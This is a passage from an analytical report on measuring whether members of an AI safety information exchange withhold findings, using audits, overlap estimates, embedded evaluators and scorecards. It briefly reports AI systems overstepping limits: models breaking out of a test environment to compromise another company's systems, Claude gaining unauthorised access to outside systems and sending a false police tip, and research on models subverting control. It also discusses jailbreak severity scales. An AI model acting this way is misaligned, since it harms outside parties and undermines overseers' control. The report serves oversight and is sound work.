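These methods need many similar items, so they could work for an exchange that receives thousands of malicious addresses but not for one that receives a dozen unusual findings a year. The reward for careful rating also shrinks when serious reports are rare. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, it falls from 0.115 to about 0.014 when the share of serious reports falls from 20% to 2%, and a reward that small probably won't justify the testing.

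They also need observers who make independent mistakes. If two AI developers use the same AI model to assess reports, it will often make the same mistake for both, and the scoring rule will reward them for agreeing. Pooling mechanisms assume that members measure the same thing. A small rural bank and a global investment bank may face different attacks, so honest data from the rural bank could look invented.

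Preventing collusion is probably the hardest condition for a small exchange to meet. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that members don't know whose ratings the exchange will compare with theirs. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison at random after everyone has submitted. Random choice makes collusion hard to arrange among 50 members, but five AI developers whose staff know each other could agree on their answers in one phone call.

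### When one member is right and the rest are wrong

The most valuable report an exchange receives may be one that contradicts every other member. Suppose a developer correctly calls an attack serious and the others, whose tests missed it, call it minor. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with the earlier numbers, the developer scores 0 for agreement on this report and loses an average of 0.565 for agreement on different reports. If it had said "minor" like the others, it would have earned an average of 0.435. The correct rating therefore earns a full point less than the wrong one, and the developer needs about nine ordinary ratings to earn that much.

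Peer prediction handles unusual opinions better, but only if the developer thinks others may well share them. Suppose it used a new testing method and is 95% sure that the next developer will see nothing. With the forecasts from the earlier example, it expects to score −0.62 if it says "serious" and −0.39 if it says "minor", so it does better by lying. Miller and colleagues recognise that private knowledge can have this effect, and they propose letting raters report that knowledge separately. The developer could then explain that most tests will miss the attack, and the exchange could adjust its forecast, but the exchange would have to believe an explanation it can't yet check.

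Science may have the same problem. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* argues that reviewers tend to favour papers that share their assumptions, which pushes researchers towards safe projects, and it proposes prediction competitions as a possible fix. A member that disagrees with all the others could likewise predict what they will see if it is right, for example that a given text will get a rival's model to provide forbidden help in at least 3 of 10 attempts. The others could then settle the dispute with a few tests instead of a vote, which would not show who is right.

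### Which reports need reproduction

An exchange can choose a method according to how many members are able to observe the same thing.

| Report | Who can observe it | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Routine indicators | Many members | Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with some trusted raters |
| Measurements of a common attack | Many members, with similar systems | Data pooling |
| Advice on how to respond | Each recipient, after trying it | Ratings, published as averages |
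| New attack on AI models | One member at first | Reproduction by others |
| Root cause of an accident at one firm | Only that firm | Inspection of its records |

Serious new findings are few enough that an exchange could try to reproduce all of them. Dasgupta and Ghosh reject random checks by the organiser as wasteful, but they had in mind crowdsourcing sites with far more tasks than any expert could repeat. Until the exchange has tried to reproduce a finding, it should leave the finder's rating unscored, because a penalty would teach members to keep such findings to themselves. An attempt may fail because the attack depends on a setting missing from the report, so the exchange should ask for that detail and try again before it marks the report down.

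## Finding what was never submitted

Scoring, rating and reproduction only cover reports that members submit, so a member can do well on all three and still withhold its most serious finding. To estimate what is missing, an exchange needs evidence from outside its own pool of reports. Such evidence is usually better at showing that findings are missing than at showing why.

### What hospital reporting systems missed

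The clearest measurement of missing reports comes from medicine. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), from the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, compared hospitals' incident reports with patients' medical records, which staff keep whether or not anyone reports an incident.

The auditors began with a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Coders and nurses screened the records for signs of harm, and physicians reviewed the 420 cases they flagged. The physicians identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The auditors then described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether its reporting system had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 events, and their systems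 had captured 40 of them, or 14%.

All 189 hospitals that answered had a reporting system, but staff were no better at reporting the worst harm than less serious harm. They reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability.

The hospitals' administrators mostly attributed the missing reports to staff not recognising the events as something to report, rather than to a cover-up. They thought this was true of 62% of all the events, often because nobody had made a visible error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly report but hadn't reported this time. The administrators suspected that these staff were short of time or assumed a colleague would report the event.

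The pattern of reports supports the administrators' view that staff were confused rather than concealing events, though the administrators were partly guessing and had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation. Staff reported every patient fall, a common focus of hospital safety work, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. A fall is probably no less embarrassing than a catheter infection, so fear of blame doesn't explain the difference well. None of the 34 hospitals where the auditors interviewed administrators had a list of events that staff must report.

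If the administrators were right, an exchange that treated all 253 missing reports as withheld would have been wrong about roughly 180 of them. Even if staff had reported every event of the kinds they commonly report, the systems would have captured only 38% of events.

Even when hospital staff had reported an event, the people responsible for patient safety there couldn't access the information in a quarter of cases. The same could easily happen at an AI developer, where the testers who find an attack may never speak to the person who handles the exchange.

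### Comparing reports with other records

An exchange can make the same comparison using records that members create for other reasons, such as breach notices to regulators, warnings to customers and release notes for software fixes. It lists the in-scope events in those records and counts how many of them members also reported to the exchange.

Suppose the records show 40 serious incidents at one member, and the exchange received reports of 10, or 25%. The exchange looks at what the member did about the other 30. If the member wrote a fix or warned customers in 12 of those cases, somebody there had recognised the danger, and the member should explain why it didn't report them. The other 18 may be like the catheter infections.

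This comparison misses dangers that leave no outside trace. If an AI developer discovers an attack in testing and fixes it without telling anyone, no regulator will have a record of it. The comparison therefore works better for accidents than for discoveries, but a safety exchange needs reports of both.

The other records can also be incomplete. The hospital auditors asked about events two years after they happened, and warned that some hospitals may have lost the reports or been unwilling to release them. If so, the systems captured more than 14% of the events.

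The auditors recommended that federal agencies list potentially reportable events, and an exchange could usefully do the same. A list with examples would help honest members recognise what to send and make ignorance a less convincing excuse for not reporting.

They also wanted hospital accreditors to get guidance on assessing how hospitals collect reports. Accreditors had said they mostly looked at how hospitals used the information, and examined its collection only if a problem emerged. The HHS Office of Inspector General closed this recommendation in July 2024 as superseded, which doesn't show whether hospitals now capture more. The 14% figure covers a single month in 2008, so it is better evidence of how badly a reporting system can fail than of how well hospitals report today.

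### Estimating the total from overlap

When no other records exist, an exchange can estimate how many dangers there are from how often its members find the same ones. Ecologists count fish in a similar way. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in the next. For two members A and B:

*estimated total = findings known to A × findings known to B / findings known to both*

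Suppose member A knows of 20 findings, member B knows of 15, and 6 of these are known to both. B has found 6 of A's 20, or 30%. If B has found the same share of all findings, its 15 are 30% of the total, so the total is 50. The two members know of 29 different findings between them, which leaves about 21 that neither has found.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Five matches instead of six would raise it to 60, and seven would lower it to 43. A standard small-sample formula gives 47, with a margin of error of about 20.

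The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes members search independently and that every danger is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100 dangers, of which 20 are easy to find and 80 are hard. Each of two members has a 60% chance of finding any easy one and a 5% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each finds 16 dangers and they share about 7.4, which gives an estimated total of only 35. The estimate is too low because nearly all the shared dangers are easy ones. Together the members know about 25 different dangers, so the exchange would conclude that only about 10 were left to find, when there were about 75. Members who use the same testing tools or read the same research would produce the same error.

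Specialisation, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. If A tests chatbots and B tests coding agents, they will seldom find the same thing. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because they rarely match another finding. If 5 of B's 15 findings were false alarms, the correct estimate would be 33 instead of 50.

Withholding adds another bias, because the exchange can count only the findings that members send. In this table, A sends all 20 of its findings, and the true total is 50.

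| What B sends | B's reports | Matches with A | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15 | 6 | 50 |
| Two-thirds of its findings, chosen at random | 10 | 4 | 50 |
| All 6 that A also has, and 4 of its other 9 | 10 | 6 | 33 |
| Only 2 that A also has, and 8 of its other 9 | 10 | 2 | 100 |

Random withholding leaves the estimated total unchanged, because the number of matches falls along with the number of reports. But a self-interested member would prefer to withhold the findings its rivals lack, which is the worst kind of withholding and makes the pool look more complete. The exchange then holds 24 different findings and estimates a total of 33, so it appears to have 72% of all findings when it has 48%.

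The last row could come from an honest member that doesn't repeat what A has already reported. An exchange can avoid this error by asking members to submit what they know before it circulates anyone else's reports.

Overlap can at best show how much the whole exchange is missing. It can't show whether B failed to find the other dangers or found them and didn't send them, so it gives no grounds for accusing anybody.

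### Auditing a member's own log

The most direct way to find unsent reports is to read the member's internal records. The auditor takes a log of test results and incidents for a fixed period, draws a random sample, and decides which entries the exchange's rules covered. The auditor then checks which of those the member sent, when, and in how much detail.

Suppose a member's log has 2,000 entries for the year. The auditor samples 200 and judges 40 to be in scope. The member kept back 10 of those 40, or 25%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Across the whole log, that suggests about 100 unsent findings, give or take 60. To halve the margin, the auditor would have to read about four times as many entries.

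Judgements about scope can matter more than the sampling. If the member persuades the auditor that 8 of the 10 unsent entries were out of scope, the unsent share falls from 25% to about 6%. The exchange should therefore have two reviewers separately judge whether each entry is in scope, before they learn whether the member sent it, and should publish how often the reviewers disagreed.

A random sample is also likely to miss a single withheld finding, however dangerous, because the chance that it is among the 200 sampled entries is 10%. The auditor could read every entry marked "critical" and sample the rest, but a member that expected this could mark its most valuable findings "minor".

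The audit also depends on staff keeping an honest log, and they may never write down a sensitive finding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends that outside evaluators of AI developers combine documents with interviews and direct access to systems, and check each against the others. An engineer might mention an attack that isn't in the log, or the code might contain a fix for a problem that nobody recorded. But staff may censor themselves when an evaluator is present, or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluator can't see.

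Surprise visits can help because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a predictable schedule gives a company time to tidy its documents. They note that inspectors in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and food hygiene make unannounced visits. Surprise matters less for a log audit if the software keeps every earlier version of each entry.

Companies have a legal reason to resist sharing incident reports, because doing so may expose the reports to compelled disclosure, for example in a lawsuit. An auditor who reads the log on the company's premises and takes away only the totals would create fewer documents for a court to demand, though a court might still ask what the auditor saw.

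A large company can probably afford an audit, though it is expensive. If two reviewers each spend an hour on every one of 200 entries, the audit takes 400 hours, or about ten weeks of one person's time. A full investigation costs far more. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Charnock and colleagues report that the review covered about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, grew from two days on site to six, and used roughly $400,000 of AI computing.

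An audit also shows how often a member has something to report, which the exchange needs to know to interpret a member's silence.

### Who could audit an AI developer

Outside evaluators already work inside two large AI developers. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

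Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI set up its programme to audit reports to an exchange. METR's task at Anthropic is to assess the risks from the company's models, and it has also examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. OpenAI's assessors are to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. As part of OpenAI's programme, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them or their successors under control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the scope of this study.

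Transluce's scope is narrower still. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. They can see selected tests, transcripts and safety documents, and OpenAI decides whether they get anything more. Transluce writes that this is not comparable to employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised.

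Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what an exchange would need. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says embedded evaluators can verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments, and a promise to share findings with rivals would be a natural one to check. But it also says there are no standards yet for what these evaluators may see or how they should report it.

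The restrictions on publishing would also have to change. An exchange needs only a few numbers, such as that the auditor judged 40 entries to be in scope and found 10 unsent. Those numbers would help a rival very little, but under terms like Transluce's they would still be non-public information, which OpenAI can ask to redact. Members would have to agree before the audit that these totals are exempt from redaction. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and an attack found on such a model might work on other developers' models too.

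According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That delay makes sense for an unfixed flaw, but it does not justify postponing a count of unsent reports.

Some of the existing terms would suit an exchange well. Transluce will report publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Under similar terms, if a member refused to show an auditor part of its log, the other members would at least know.

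Since METR is present in both companies, one person might be able to read both logs. That person could count the findings that both companies know, and so base the overlap estimate on what each company knows instead of what it sends. They could also see, for example, that one company had found an attack in March and the other had discovered it for itself in May. Confidentiality rules presumably forbid such comparisons now, and both companies would have to agree to them.

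An auditor that depends on a company for continued access may also become lenient. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or having their colleagues outside the company review the findings. It would also help if all members of an exchange paid for the audits jointly, so that no auditor depended on the company it was auditing.

### Sending every member the same flaw

An exchange could test its members with a finding it already knows about, without reading anybody's log. An outside researcher discovers a flaw that affects every member and reports it to each one on the same day, through that member's usual channel. OpenAI, for example, invites researchers to report security flaws through a bug bounty programme. The exchange then records which members pass the report on, and how quickly.

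The exchange would have to hold incoming reports until the test ended. Otherwise, the first report would reach everyone and the remaining members would have no reason to send theirs. The delay would do less harm than usual because the researcher would already have told every member about the flaw.

Failing to pass on one test flaw is weak evidence that a member is a free-rider. Suppose that in the exchange with 50 members, the 40 honest members pass on a test flaw 80% of the time and the 10 free-riders do so 10% of the time. On average, 9 free-riders and 8 honest members will fail a single test, so a member that fails has about a 53% chance of being a free-rider. After three tests, about 7 free-riders and fewer than one honest member will have failed every time, so a member that fails all three has a 96% chance of being a free-rider.

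That figure depends heavily on how good honest members are at recognising what to report, and the hospital study suggests they may be very bad at it. If they pass on only 30% of test flaws, about 14 of the 40 honest members fail all three tests, and a member with three failures has only a 35% chance of being a free-rider. Failures at one company may also share a cause. If the team that handles the bug bounty has never heard of the exchange, for example, the member will fail every test until somebody tells the team about it.

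Passing the tests is not very reassuring either, because a member is least likely to hide a flaw that it knows an outside researcher has seen and may publish. It could share every flaw that outsiders report and still withhold everything its own staff discover.

The tests also put trust at risk. Members join an exchange to get honest warnings from each other, and they may resent learning that it has deceived them. Their staff might start to assume that real reports from researchers are probably tests. Testing with an invented flaw would be worse than testing with a real one, because members would waste time on it and might raise a false alarm.

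Members should therefore consent in advance. The rules could allow, for example, two tests a year at unannounced times, just as many companies warn employees to expect fake phishing emails. The exchange should use only real flaws, tell members about each test soon afterward, and give each member its own result privately first. A member that fails could then show where the report got stuck, and only repeated, unexplained failures would count against it.

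An exchange can get some of the same evidence without deceiving anyone. Researchers often report one flaw to several companies, and security papers often state when the researchers notified each company. The exchange could compare those dates with its own records. Flaws found by embedded evaluators could serve the same purpose. During a trial at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found that a bug had left some of the company's AI agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, according to Charnock and colleagues. Such an evaluator knows when the company learned of the problem.

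### What comes out later

Some withheld findings become known months or years later, when the member publishes its own research, is sued, or loses an employee who is willing to talk. By then it is often too late to protect anyone, but the findings can show what the member knew at the time.

A research paper is the easiest evidence to get. If a developer publishes a paper in November about an attack and dates the experiments to March, the exchange can check whether it received a report in between. The developer may reply that it had only a strange result in March and didn't understand it until September. Earlier drafts or the date of a fix could help show when the developer understood the result.

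Lawsuits can produce stronger evidence, because courts can order companies to hand over emails and internal reports. But lawsuits are slow, they usually follow harm serious enough to sue over, and a settlement may keep the documents secret. Staff may also write less down if their company expects its records to end up in court, which makes log audits harder.

Former employees can explain why the company didn't send a report, something documents often can't do. But they may have a grievance, misremember events or know only part of the story. They may help most by telling an auditor which records to look at. Charnock and colleagues argue that agreements for embedded assessments should preserve whistleblowing rights, and an exchange could ask its members to make a similar exception in employees' confidentiality agreements.

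With all three kinds of evidence, the exchange has to establish who knew what. An engineer may have seen the attack work without realising it was dangerous, and a manager may have realised it was dangerous without knowing that the exchange's rules covered it. Strategic withholding requires somebody who knew both things and decided not to send the report, and a dated test result alone can't prove that. It is easy to mistake such a result for proof after an accident, when the one entry that mattered stands out from the other 1,999 more than it did before.

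Later discovery can show the minimum number of findings a member failed to report, but not the share it withholds. Suppose papers and court documents eventually show that a member had known about 12 of the attacks that became public in a year and had reported 7 of them. The member failed to report at least 5 findings, but the exchange can't conclude that it withholds five-twelfths of everything it finds, because harmful and newsworthy findings are much more likely to come out.

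The prospect of exposure may still change members' behavior. In the earlier example, an AI developer would send a full report only if the chance of detecting a token one exceeded 28%, and the exchange detected 10%. Suppose that a log audit adds a 10% chance of finding the withheld details and later discovery adds 15%. If the three chances are independent, the combined chance is about 31%, just above the threshold. In practice they are not fully independent, because a developer that never writes a finding down is harder to catch in both an audit and a lawsuit. Managers also give less weight to a penalty that may come in three years than to one that comes next month.

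## Measuring contributions among a few AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange for large AI developers has only six members. It publishes almost nothing about what they send each other, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them is free-riding. The members could find out much more, because six companies can examine each other far more closely than 50 banks could.

### What the Forum has made public

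The Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed the voluntary agreement of March 2025, after the Forum had spent about a year working out the agreement's scope with the members' experts and lawyers. It had also tried out briefings on material members had already published. One covered several jailbreaks published by Anthropic, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards.

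According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members share three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them. A report might name a likely attacker or list indicators.
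- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says that members have shared the information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this has supported their safety work. It does not give the number of reports, their timing, a breakdown by member or any measure of quality. In May, the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it did not describe any.

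In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told a House subcommittee in June that all six members were party to the agreement and that such channels should focus on signal rather than volume, but he gave no figures. The Forum's September list of publications shows no newer update on the exchange. The Forum also planned to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership, but it was still working on this in May.

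Suppose the six members sent 60 reports in the first year. Everything the Forum has published would be accurate whether each member sent ten useful reports or one sent 55 useful reports and the other five sent one token report each. The public record therefore can't show whether there was hidden free-riding.

### Sharing against a common competitor

The most widely reported sharing through the Forum concerns a threat to its members' profits. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were exchanging information to detect "adversarial distillation" by competitors in breach of their terms of service. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. OpenAI confirmed its participation, according to Roya News' *Rare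 alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*. US officials have estimated that such copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars in profits a year (Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026)).

Members have good reason to share this kind of finding. In the earlier example, a full report cost the developer 30 units, 12 of them in lost advantage over its rivals. Telling those rivals about a copier in China gives away little advantage, so the cost falls to about 18. If the rivals then shut the copier out, the developer also faces less low-priced competition. If that is worth 15 units, the full report's net cost is 3, compared with 12 for a token report once the risk of detection is included.

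Members probably share more readily when the threat is commercial, but the evidence is thin. Journalists may be more likely to hear about a fight with Chinese competitors than about a jailbreak that helps people make weapons. Distillation is also a safety problem because, as Meserole told Congress, it transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, especially about distillation, which suggests that lawyers may be limiting even this exchange. The Forum could test whether members share more readily when the threat is commercial by comparing how long they hold back findings about distillation and about jailbreaks.

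### Attacks that recipients can rerun

Jailbreaks are the easiest findings to value, because each recipient can try them on its own models. A developer that shares 200 old jailbreaks looks generous, even if none of them still works on any model. Late reporting is the most likely form of withholding, since the developer that found a jailbreak can always say it was fixing its own models first.

A suitable measure of a developer's contribution is the number of attacks it shares that work on at least one recipient's current model when they arrive, and that this recipient didn't already know about. If 12 of 200 shared jailbreaks work on a recipient's model and the recipients already knew about 7 of those, the sender gets credit for 5. An outdated attack gets no credit, and neither does a summary that leaves out the attack's text. Recipients may not want to admit that a rival's attack worked on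 their models, so a neutral tester would be more reliable.

The exchange also needs a measure of how much each attack matters. In a post about its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic proposed a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily attackers could find it. The sum of these scores determines a level from 0 to 4. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that in November the Forum proposed its own rating system, based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

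An exchange shouldn't add up the levels of a member's reports. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each is four times as serious, one attack at level 4 matters as much as 64 attacks at level 1, but adding the levels would count it as equal to only four of them.

Anthropic's scale also gives a public jailbreak the highest score for being easy to find and gives a secret one a score of zero, which makes sense for judging danger. But recipients gain more from a report of a secret jailbreak, because they couldn't have read about it elsewhere, so an exchange should leave this criterion out when it scores reports.

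The scale could also help measure how much value a report loses through delay. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found the flaw. It would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. An exchange could score each attack as of the day the member confirmed it and again as of the day the report arrived, and use the difference as a rough measure of the lost value.

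Outside tests can show whether members' defences are converging, but not why. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use.

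Google, which is also in the Forum, may have known about Anthropic's and OpenAI's best defences and not yet installed them, or decided that they would block too many harmless requests. Google's lack of these defences therefore doesn't show that the other two companies withheld them. The agreement's categories also describe dangers rather than defences, so a member could comply by sharing every attack it finds and none of its fixes.

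### Indicators that recipients can match

Recipients can compare threat indicators with their own logs. Members who withhold information will most likely do so by submitting trivial reports, because exporting thousands of old addresses and banned accounts takes almost no effort.

The exchange should therefore count confirmed matches that the recipient hadn't already flagged. Suppose one member sends 10,000 addresses. Of these, 40 match activity at some recipient, but 36 of those were already blocked. Another member sends 50 addresses, of which 12 match, and 2 of those were already blocked. The first member has contributed 4 new matches and the second has contributed 10. Recipients can report these numbers without showing anyone their logs.

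An indicator with no match today may still be useful, so recipients should keep checking it for as long as it is likely to stay valid. If the attacker first appears in a recipient's logs 12 days after the report, the recipient had 12 days' warning. The logs therefore provide a reasonable estimate of lead time, which is usually guesswork.

Matching works badly when an attacker uses different accounts and addresses for each company. Recipients then need a description of how the attacker behaves, such as the order in which it sends certain requests. They can search their logs for this behavior too, but the search takes longer and produces more false matches.

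### Capabilities that only one company can see

Capabilities of concern are much harder to measure. Suppose a developer discovers, two months before launch, that its new model can carry out a kind of cyberattack that no earlier model could. Telling its rivals would reveal how good the model is. The rule that recipients may use the information only for safety gives some protection, but nobody can prove that a rival's product managers ignored what they heard. The rivals also can't check the developer's claim, because they don't have the model.

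The developer will be tempted to wait until launch, when it would publish its test results anyway. A report that arrives on launch day may be complete and accurate, but it adds almost nothing to what the other members could read in the published results. The exchange could measure this withholding by recording how many days before launch the other members heard about the capability.

Scheduled reports would work better than waiting for members to volunteer information. Before each major launch, a member would run an agreed set of tests and tell the others whether the model had crossed an agreed threshold for each danger. Every launch would produce a result, so the others would know that a member that sent nothing was withholding one, as in Grossman's example of the apple seller. Reporting only whether the model crossed a threshold would also let the member avoid revealing how far ahead it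 was. A member could still run the tests carelessly, so outside assessors like those already working at Anthropic and OpenAI would have to check them.

Agreed tests can't cover capabilities that nobody has thought of, so the exchange could also ask questions when members with similar models report different things. Meserole argues that AI capabilities have followed fairly steady trends. For example, researchers forecast in early 2025 that the best score on a programming benchmark would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of that year, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93%. If one member reports a dangerous capability and another with an equally strong model reports nothing, the second may not have looked, may have looked and found nothing, or may be withholding what it found. Their testers could narrow down the reason by talking to each other.

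### What changes with six members

With so few members, it is hard to tell statistically why a member is silent. Suppose that each member makes an average of one capability finding a year, at random times. An honest member then has a 37% chance of finding nothing in a given year, and there is a 94% chance that at least one of six honest members will be silent because it found nothing.

Anonymity hardly works either, because each member knows that a report or a low rating came from one of only five other companies.

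On the other hand, the members can examine individual reports in detail. If each of the six sends ten reports a year, each receives 50 from the others, and could test about one a week and answer a short questionnaire about it. The log audit described earlier took about ten weeks of one person's time, so auditing all six members would take about 60 weeks, which companies of this size can easily spare.

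Members can also respond directly to a company that withholds information. In a large exchange, one member's silence hardly affects what the others send, but each of these companies depends on only five others and may share less with one that gives little back. Free-riders therefore have more to lose, but mistakes also do more harm, because a company that wrongly suspects a rival may share less, and the rival may then do the same.

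### Finding out late and telling others late

A developer can tell others about a danger soon after discovering it and still be months late, because the developer took so long to notice it. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in autumn 2026 are examples.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, or got around restrictions on real websites. In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this more than two months later. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)), and Anthropic published its report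 two days later.

The exchange would need one more measure to describe this:

*detection delay = time found − time the event happened*

If Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after it was sent, detection took at least 62 days, and Anthropic then took at most 19 days to tell the police. The police called the delay in "detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Their complaint is fair, but most of the delay was a failure of monitoring, which is not evidence that Anthropic withheld information.

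An earlier case took even longer to detect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, which happened in January. Anthropic discovered it in August after coming across more transcripts while preparing material for METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It published these findings on 9 September, less than six weeks after discovering the fourth incident but more than seven months after it happened.

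Anthropic hasn't said whether or when it told the Forum's other members about any of these incidents, so outsiders can't calculate its holding time for the exchange. It's also unclear whether the agreement covers the false tip. Model autonomy is one of the Forum's examples of a capability of concern, but Anthropic considered the tip's impact minimal.

Other developers could still have used the finding. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. A rival running a similar test could have added that prohibition in a minute. Anthropic left out some details and the names of the organisations involved, partly at the organisations' request, but rivals wouldn't have needed that information to make the change.

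An exchange that judged members only by holding time would reward them for not looking for incidents, because a developer can't hold back an incident it never discovers. Judging them by detection delay would be little better, because a developer that never searched would have no delays to report. Anthropic's delays are known because it went back and searched. The exchange should therefore also ask each member what share of its test transcripts it checks, and how.

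### A minimal scorecard

An exchange could summarise members' conduct every year without revealing any finding. The figures here are invented and cover five firms.

| Firm | Reports sent | New and usable for at least one recipient | Median holding time | Required fields marked "withheld" | In-scope findings never sent, in an audit sample of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 18 (75%) | 6 days | 5% | 1 |
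| B | 61 | 7 (11%) | 9 days | 4% | 2 |
| C | 12 | 10 (83%) | 41 days | 8% | 1 |
| D | 15 | 5 (33%) | 8 days | 55% | 1 |
| E | 6 | 6 (100%) | 4 days | 0% | 7 |

B sends mostly trivial reports, C sends good ones late, and D removes too much from its reports. E would look like the best member without the audit, because it shares a few excellent findings quickly and in full. The audit shows that it keeps most of its other findings to itself.

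The audit samples are too small for the difference between 1 and 2 unsent findings to be meaningful. E's result is much less likely to be chance, since a firm that withheld only 10% of its findings would have 7 or more unsent in a sample of 10 about once in 100,000 audits. E may still not be free-riding, because its testers may never have heard of the exchange, but the scorecard gives the other members a reason to ask E why it didn't send the findings.

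Combining the columns into a single score, as the Cyber Threat Alliance does with its points, would hide these differences. B's volume might offset its lack of substance, and the members would no longer know what to ask each firm to change.

The table also combines all three categories, so it wouldn't show if a firm shared every jailbreak but no capability findings. A breakdown by category would show this, but it should go only to members. If a public breakdown showed that C had reported its first capability of concern a month before a launch, the count alone would reveal the finding.

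Someone independent would have to collect the figures. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies are modelling the authority on FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The authority could run the audits, but it would be judging its own founders, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft might not trust an auditor set up by three of their rivals.

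### Whether publishing it would make members less candid

Members may share less if they expect the figures to become public. A journalist who saw that A had sent 24 reports might conclude that A had the most dangerous models, when A may only have searched hardest for problems. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value when companies fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position. This fear is reasonable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged narrow jailbreak.

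This is a good argument for leaving the number of reports out of the public version, and little would be lost, since that number is the least informative measure of a firm's conduct. It is a weaker argument against publishing the other columns. If a firm responded by sharing less, its next audit would show more unsent findings, so it couldn't improve its figures that way. But it could tell its staff to write less down, and the auditor would have to use interviews to check for that.

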